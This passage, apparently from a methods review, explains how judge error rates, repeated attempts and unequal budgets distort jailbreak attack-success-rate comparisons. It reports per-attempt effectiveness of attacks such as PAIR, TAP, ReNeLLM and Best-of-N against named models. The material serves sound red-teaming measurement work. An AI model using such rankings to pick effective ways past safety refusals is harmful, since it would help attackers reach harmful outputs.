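Pal's human check covered about 80 replies per model, too few to estimate the judge's false-positive rate precisely. Even if all 80 had been failed attacks and the judge had flagged none of them, the rate could be as high as 4.5%. Agreement between the judge and the human checker also fell as attack success rates rose, with a correlation of −0.96. The judge's error rates therefore probably differ between models, although the correction assumes they are the same.

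### When the judge errs differently on each model or attack

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both really comply with 50% of attacks. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different mistakes. The observed rates imply these error rates:

| System | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

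Two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ by 14 percentage points in attack success rate, with a relative risk of 1.3 and an odds ratio of 1.8. Readers could not detect this false difference if a paper reported only the judge's accuracy on each system.

Some evidence suggests that such differences occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a harmless style of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks can differ in the same way, because some produce more of the incoherent replies that common judges count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the less effective attack can then have the higher observed success rate.

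Repeated attempts raise the observed success rate of an attack that never works, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. If a request counts as a success when the judge flags any of K responses, and the judge's errors are independent, that observed rate is 1 − (1 − fp)^K, where fp is the judge's false-positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 1% gives 39.5% after 50 attempts. Compared with a control that allows one attempt, the attack would appear to add 38.5 percentage points, with an odds ratio of 65.

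*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a related problem in real attacks. When an attack relies on many samples, a single flagged response is weak evidence that the model complied. Correcting for wrongly flagged responses substantially lowers several published-style success rates. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

### The error rates of the MLCommons judge

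Maple and colleagues report that, on human-labelled responses, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates applied to the benchmark itself, every observed rate would lie between 37.9% and 83.6%. All the published rates for the eleven hazards are below 37.9%, and even those under attack reach only 22.7%. For violent crimes, with a baseline of 1.56%, the Rogan–Gladen estimator would give a true baseline of −80%.

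The judge must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled sample. For plain requests about violent crimes, the false-positive rate can't have been much above the baseline of 1.56%.

Part of the explanation may be that the labelled sample (859 responses, from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 systems) contained only responses to attacks, which Maple and colleagues describe as harder to judge than responses to plain requests. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark's rates under attack are also too low. The labelled sample probably contained more borderline responses and fewer outright refusals than the benchmark did. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. Nine reviewers agreed well on the first 40 responses (reliability 0.88), but a single person labelled the rest.

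If the judge's error rates differ between conditions, an attack can appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe responses in both conditions, but wrongly flags 1% of safe responses to plain requests and 9.6% of safe responses to attacks. If the true unsafe rate were 12.2% in both conditions, the observed rates would be 11.1% and 18.7%, the same as the benchmark's overall results.

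For violent crimes, sampling error almost certainly cannot explain the 15-point difference, but a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% on plain requests and 16% under attack would be enough to produce all of it, along with the odds ratio of 12.6. The published error rates are too uncertain to rule out that the attacks failed, though this doesn't show that they did.

A small false-positive rate in the control condition alone would have the opposite effect. A rate of 1% would account for about two of the three unsafe control responses for violent crimes. Removing those two would triple the relative risk but add only one percentage point to the difference.

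Maple and colleagues expect their relative grades to cancel some of the judge's error. Dividing by the reference system's rate cancels the effect of the judge's sensitivity if it is the same for both systems, but it doesn't cancel the effect of a shared false-positive rate. If one system's true rate is 10% and the reference system's is 2%, the true ratio is 5. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the observed ratio is about 2. Maple and colleagues also warn that the judge's errors may vary between conditions and so may not cancel.

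### Checking responses by hand

Researchers should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model in each condition, using checkers who don't know which model or condition a response came from. When the baseline is very low, the simplest method is to read every control response that the judge flagged. In Pal's study, that would be about seven responses for each model with a 1.8% baseline. Near 100%, it is better to read every response that the judge labelled as a failure. In both cases, researchers still need to check a random sample of the remaining responses to find errors in the other direction.

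Showing that a false-positive rate is low takes many responses. A researcher needs about 200 real failures with no false flags to establish that the rate is below 1.8%, and about 740 to establish that it is below 0.5%.

Researchers can sample more efficiently by including extra responses near the judge's threshold, where errors are most likely, and then weighting the results back to the full set. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) used this method on 250 responses from four conditions. Switching to human labels would have raised one condition's success rate by 7.2 percentage points and lowered another's by 3.4. The main results stayed in the same order, but the difference between those two conditions changed by more than 10 points.

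Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked 600 responses from four models for the research organisation FAR.AI. Their judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. On Opus 4.7 it flagged none of 100 failures, which is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3.7%. That model produced no successes, so they could not estimate the judge's sensitivity on it from the sample.

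Human labels need checking too. At first the judge appeared to have missed all five successes on GPT-5.5, but when reviewers reread those responses without seeing the earlier labels, they classified all five as failures. The reviewers reread only the 84 responses on which human and judge disagreed, so mistakes that both made remain in the data, and the final error rates may be too low.

A high miss rate is a particular problem when a study uses a high pass mark. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. In biology, their judge missed 20 of 60 successes, so a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fail to qualify. But ten jailbreaks did qualify in biology on Grok 4.3, which suggests that the judge misses a smaller share of successes when an attack is strong. Correcting with a single average miss rate can therefore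 make the highest success rates too high.

### Intervals that include the judge's uncertainty

A corrected rate is uncertain because both the observed rate and the judge's error rates are estimates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the variance that includes both. In the notation used here it is

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × se(1 − se)/m + (1 − p)² × fp(1 − fp)/r] / (se − fp)²

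where n is the number of responses the judge labelled, m the number of human-checked successes and r the number of human-checked failures. When p is near 0%, the checked successes hardly matter and the checked failures matter a great deal. Near 100%, the reverse is true.

In one example, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which an earlier study had estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

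The same thing would happen with Qwen2.5-72B in Pal's study. If the 1% false-positive rate came from two false flags among 200 checked failures, the corrected baseline of 0.9% would have a standard error of 1.1 points. Its 95% interval would include zero, so the intervals for the relative risk and the odds ratio would have no upper limit. The corrected gain of 12.1 points would have a margin of error of only about 4.5 points.

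This formula is a rough guide, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the normal-approximation interval based on it performs poorly. Resampling is more flexible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct a language model's judgments about pairs of peer-review comments. For a jailbreak study, the steps would be:

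1. Resample the requests, keeping all the responses to each one together.
2. Resample the human-checked successes and failures for each model and condition.
3. Recalculate the error rates, the corrected success rates and the effect.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results.

If the checkers found no false positives, the second step will never produce any, and the interval will be too narrow. A prior on the false-positive rate, or a separate calculation at its upper limit, avoids this.

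Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves labelling, but it can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions where the true difference in accuracy was +4.8 points. With shared error rates, the corrected estimate was −33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from −64 to +53.

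The correction failed because the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on one of the models. Its sensitivity on that model exceeded its false-positive rate by only 9 percentage points, and the estimator divides by that difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference for each model and weakening the claim if the difference is small or varies between models.

### A range of error rates over which the conclusion holds

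When there are too few human checks to determine the judge's error rates, a researcher can state which error rates would overturn the conclusion. Edwards and colleagues advise excluding any combination of error rates that could not have produced the data. For a judge that is better than chance, the false-positive rate can't exceed the observed success rate and the sensitivity can't be below it, apart from sampling error. These limits apply separately to each model and condition.

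In Pal's comparison, if the judge's sensitivity is 90% on every model, the small models have the larger average shift only if the false-positive rate is below about 1%. In the MLCommons benchmark, if sensitivity is the same in both conditions, the overall increase under attack is real unless the judge's false-positive rate is about nine percentage points higher on attacked responses than on plain ones. A few hundred human-checked responses from each condition could test the MLCommons result. Pal's would need many more, because it depends on differences of less than one percentage point in the false-positive rate.

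## Changing the test when success rates are saturated

More control responses and a better judge can make a comparison more precise only if the data contain both successes and failures. Suppose two attacks each succeed on all 50 requests in a benchmark. Log-odds, probits and Cohen's h depend only on the success rate, so they give both attacks the same value, which is infinite for log-odds and probits. The exact 95% interval for each attack's true success rate runs from 92.9% to 100%, which corresponds to odds of about 13 or more. One attack's true odds could therefore be 20 and the other's 20,000.

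Adding 0.5 to each count doesn't help, because the corrected odds then depend only on the number of requests.

Counting the failures shows whether a comparison near 100% has this problem. If neither attack ever failed, the interval for the odds ratio runs from zero to infinity, and the data can't rank the attacks. Even a few failures may not be enough. With 50 requests, an attack that scores 100% differs significantly from another at the usual 5% level only if the other failed at least six times, scoring 88% or less. Near 0%, the same applies to the number of successes.

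Sending more requests is a slow way to collect more failures. An attack with a true success rate of 99.8% would fail only about ten times in 5,000 requests. Changing the test so that failures become more common is often more efficient.

### How repeated attempts create a ceiling

Many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The success rate after K attempts is therefore

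ASR(K) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With enough attempts, this approaches 100% for any p above zero. The following table compares two models on which a single attempt succeeds 1% and 3% of the time:

| Attempts | Model at 1% | Model at 3% | Difference in points | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% | 16.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 95.2% | 31.8 | 1.5 | 12 |
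| 400 | 98.2% | 99.9995% | 1.8 | 1.02 | 3,600 |

The second model is three times as vulnerable per attempt in every row. Yet the difference in success rates grows from 2 to 32 percentage points and falls back to 2, the relative risk falls almost to 1, and the odds ratio rises to about 3,600. A real test might show no difference in the last row, because with 50 requests and 400 attempts at each, even the first model would score 100% about 40% of the time.

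Trying many versions of an attack has the same effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 configurations of one attack on Mistral-7B. The average configuration succeeded on 16% of 100 requests and the best on 81%, but each request succeeded with at least one configuration.

### A scale that removes the number of attempts

The formula can be rearranged so that K becomes a simple addition. Taking logarithms of the failure rate gives −ln[1 − ASR(K)] = K × [−ln(1 − p)], and taking logarithms again gives

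ln(−ln[1 − ASR(K)]) = ln K + ln[−ln(1 − p)]

The left-hand side is the complementary log-log of the success rate. On this scale, allowing K attempts adds ln K to every model's value. The two models in the table start at −4.60 and −3.49, and 100 attempts add 4.61 to both. The gap between them stays at 1.11, a factor of 3.03, for any number of attempts.

This allows comparisons between attacks with different budgets. If one attack reaches 60% in 10 attempts and another reaches 80% in 50, subtracting ln K and converting back gives success rates of 8.8% and 3.2% per attempt. The attack with the lower overall rate is therefore nearly three times as effective per attempt. But the scale doesn't help when a rate is exactly 100%, which is infinite here too.

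It also fails when some requests are easier than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because a tenth of requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest never succeed. After 100 attempts per request, about 10% of requests will have succeeded at least once, not 63%, and further attempts will add almost nothing.

When p varies across requests, the attack that leads after one attempt can also fall behind as the budget grows. For example, an attack that succeeds half the time on a fifth of requests, and never on the rest, starts at 10% and levels off at 20%. An attack that succeeds 3% of the time on every request starts at 3% but reaches 95% after 100 attempts. If each attack had the same p on every request, the one that led after one attempt would lead at every budget.

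*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. At first, an attack that makes random changes to a request had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM, which uses a specially trained model, but it had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

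They describe the spread of p across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that still hold out after N attempts is then approximately

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This share falls as a power of N instead of exponentially, because the easy requests give way first and leave the hard ones. With α at 0.4, a value from the researchers' simulations, ten times as many attempts cut the remaining share by a factor of only 2.5.

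This model used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rates after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^K to each request's own observed rate gave an average error of 12.0 points. Those predictions were too low, because the formula treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

Even the better model stops fitting after enough attempts. *Escaping Alignment* shows that because a benchmark has a finite number of requests, its single hardest request eventually dominates the failure rate, which then falls exponentially again. This happens later on benchmarks with more requests.

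### Controls need the same number of attempts

An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with a control that gets the same number. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison on Llama 2 13B in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack's score came from sampling 392 responses per request and having a scoring model pick the most promising one, while the second attack got a single response per request. A success rate of 0.6% per attempt on every request would be enough to reach 89% in 392 attempts.

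Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random the responses are), and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The published baseline, from one attempt, was 31%. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%.

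The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the figure can't be used to predict results on current models. The result still shows why controls matter, because compared with a single-attempt baseline, repetition alone would have looked like a jailbreak that raised the success rate by about 50 percentage points.

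A baseline that repeats each request can also reach a ceiling. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, at their software's default temperature. With one attempt, the baseline was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 attempts, it was 100% under a search for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language-model judge. No attack could show a gain over the 100% baseline. They recommend reporting both a single-attempt baseline and one with the same budget as the attack.

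### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

Comparisons between attacks also need equal budgets. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 11 attacks under shared limits on target calls, meaning responses from the model under attack. The table gives the average success rates of five of these attacks across five models, with 100 requests per model. Best-of-N relies on random variation, while the other four use a second language model to help them search.

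| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

TAP leads Best-of-N by 9 points at five calls, ties with it at 30 and trails it by 7 points at 100. PAIR ranks last at one call but third at five. These changes in order would remain on any scale.

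Some of the leads are less certain than others. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of 200 requests, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, a much larger gap than chance would easily explain. At 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Best-of-N failed on 8 requests and TAP on 17, and the odds ratio of 2.2 has a rough 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.3, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

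Attacks that make the same number of target calls can differ in total effort because some also call a helper model. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one target call per request but needed about 17 helper calls. PAIR needed 13 target calls but only 7 helper calls. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead keeps each attack's published settings and reports the average number of tokens (word fragments) per query beside the success rate. This reproduces the attacks faithfully, but readers must judge how much of an attack's lead comes from greater effort.

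Imposing a common budget can also change the attack itself. Nguyen and colleagues first ran two attacks on Vicuna with their original settings, and one led 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack up to five responses, the same attack trailed 16% to 66%. Its success rate fell partly because it had fewer responses and partly because it ran only one search instead of five in parallel.

### Using a smaller budget

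If repetition caused the ceiling, the simplest remedy is to report success rates at smaller budgets. This may not need new data. If a request succeeded c times in n logged attempts, the chance that a random K of those attempts include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With 5 successes in 100 attempts and K at 10, the result is 41.6%. Averaging over all requests gives the success rate at any budget up to n. The calculation requires that sampling continued after the first success and that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. For an attack that learns from earlier responses, researchers can instead count how many requests had succeeded by each attempt.

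However, a small budget represents a casual attacker rather than a persistent one, and it can move success rates from near 100% to near 0%. PAIR's 0.8% at one call is nearly as uninformative as ReNeLLM's 99.4% at 100 calls. If all requests were equally hard, a test with a fixed budget would estimate the per-attempt success rate most precisely when about 80% of requests succeeded, so the smallest budget is rarely the best. A researcher who picks the budget after seeing the results can also pick which attack looks best, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve of success rate against budget.

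### Counting attempts to the first success

The number of attempts before the first success can distinguish attacks that end with the same success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming both ended at 96.0%, but Best-of-N used an average of 27.4 target calls per request, compared with 17.9 for Rainbow Teaming.

Counting calls can show a difference between two models even when an attack always succeeds against both. ReNeLLM succeeded on all 100 requests against both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, but it took an average of 2.9 calls for the 8B and 6.8 for the 70B. The larger model may be no more resistant, though. When He and colleagues gave ReNeLLM a different helper model, the averages were 2.3 and 2.0, so the earlier difference may have been due to the first helper or to chance.

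Requests on which an attack never succeeds complicate the average. If 100 calls all fail, the number needed is known only to be above 100, and statisticians call such an observation censored. He and colleagues count it as 100, which makes the average depend on the call budget. Leaving these requests out would be worse, because it can make a much less successful attack look faster. On gpt-oss-120b, TAP succeeded on 22.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 71.0%, but among successful requests alone, the averages work out to about 36 calls for TAP and 45 for Best-of-N.

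Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, is designed for censored data. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) applied it to harmful tasks for AI agents in *Helpful to a Fault*. They allowed up to ten strategies per task, each a planned conversation of up to ten turns, and estimated the share of tasks that had succeeded by the end of each strategy. Adding up these ten shares gives a score that is higher when successes come earlier. They recommend it when final success rates are similar.

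They also estimated hazard ratios, where the hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English (95% interval). A constant hazard ratio corresponds to a constant shift on the complementary log-log scale, so it doesn't grow with the budget as the odds ratio does.

Talokar and colleagues estimated these ratios within each task, which matters when tasks differ in difficulty. The more effective attack succeeds on the easy tasks sooner, so its remaining tasks are harder on average. Its hazard pooled across tasks can then drop below that of a weaker attack, even if it is better on every task.

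The main drawback of this method is record-keeping, because researchers must log when each success occurred and define an attempt the same way for every attack. The method also helps little when nearly every request succeeds at the first attempt. For attacks that reliable, *The Great Pretender* (2026) reverses the usual rule and counts a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and every request has the same chance p of success per attempt, the rate is p^k. With k at 20, attacks that succeed 90% and 99% of the time would score 12% and 82%. This rate measures reliability, but a defender may be more worried about an attacker who needs only one success.

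### Choosing requests from the middle of the range

A pilot can identify requests whose success rates have room to rise or fall. For their 2026 persuasion study, Meincke and colleagues took substances from US federal lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, grouped them by type and tested each one without persuasion. From each group, they then drew one substance that models answered requests about only some of the time. In the main experiment, none of the seven persuasion principles had an average rate near 0% or 100%, with or without persuasion.

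Because the pilot excluded requests with success rates near 0% or 100%, the results don't describe requests in general. The study's gain of 16 percentage points is almost the largest that its overall odds ratio of 1.93 could produce from any baseline (16.3 points). The same odds ratio would raise a baseline of 1% to only 1.9%, and one of 99% to 99.5%. The odds ratio might also be quite different on the excluded requests. To estimate the average effect on all regulated substances, researchers would have to test a sample of the excluded substances too and weight the groups by size.

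Which requests are mid-range also depends on the model. One model may answer a request half the time while another always refuses it. Choosing only requests that are mid-range for every model makes comparisons easier, but leaves out the requests on which the models differ most. Researchers also need to measure the baseline again after the pilot, because of regression to the mean. Even with a mid-range baseline, the attack condition can saturate, as happened for commitment on the insult request in the 2025 study.

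Testing more resistant models is another way to separate attacks, though the ranking can differ between models. ReNeLLM's success rate was close to 100% on all five models in He and colleagues' main comparison. They then tested newer models with a limit of 20 calls and a judge that counted only its top score as a success. ReNeLLM succeeded less often than TAP on GPT-5 (31% against 50%) but more often on Gemini 3.1 Pro (54% against 12%). Averaged over these two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two attacks were nearly equal, at 35.3% and 35.0%.

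### Grading the responses

A graded score keeps information that a yes-or-no label discards. Nguyen and colleagues' language-model judge follows StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring instructions, and rates how specific and how convincing each response is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores

(specificity + convincingness − 2)/8

Scores above 0.5 count as successes, so two attacks could both have a 100% success rate even if one always gets ratings of 3 and 4 (a score of 0.63) and the other always gets 5 and 5 (a score of 1).

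The success rate and the graded score can also favour different attacks. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, He and colleagues' new attack succeeded on 46 of 100 requests and TAP on 43, but TAP had the higher average harm score (0.58 against 0.46). Talokar and colleagues graded agents by how many hand-written checks their actions passed. With hints about which tools to use, GPT-5.1's score on these checks rose from 31.4% to 36.7%, but its success rate fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. Chance could explain both changes, but the two measures can also differ because an agent sometimes completes a plan from its own knowledge, without using the tools that the checks require.

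Graded scores have ceilings too. A response rated 5 and 5 can't score higher even if it becomes more harmful, and an average of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. Equal increases in score may also represent unequal increases in harm. For example, a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 may not add as much harm as a rise from 0.7 to 0.9. Finer grades are also harder for the judge to assign. In the persuasion study, which used three levels of compliance, the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.73.

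The same average score can also reflect very different risks. An average of 0.5 could mean that every response was half useful, or that half were complete answers and the rest were refusals. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting the share of responses that score above each of several cut-offs. If every response to both attacks scores above 0.5, a cut-off of 0.8 may still separate the attacks.
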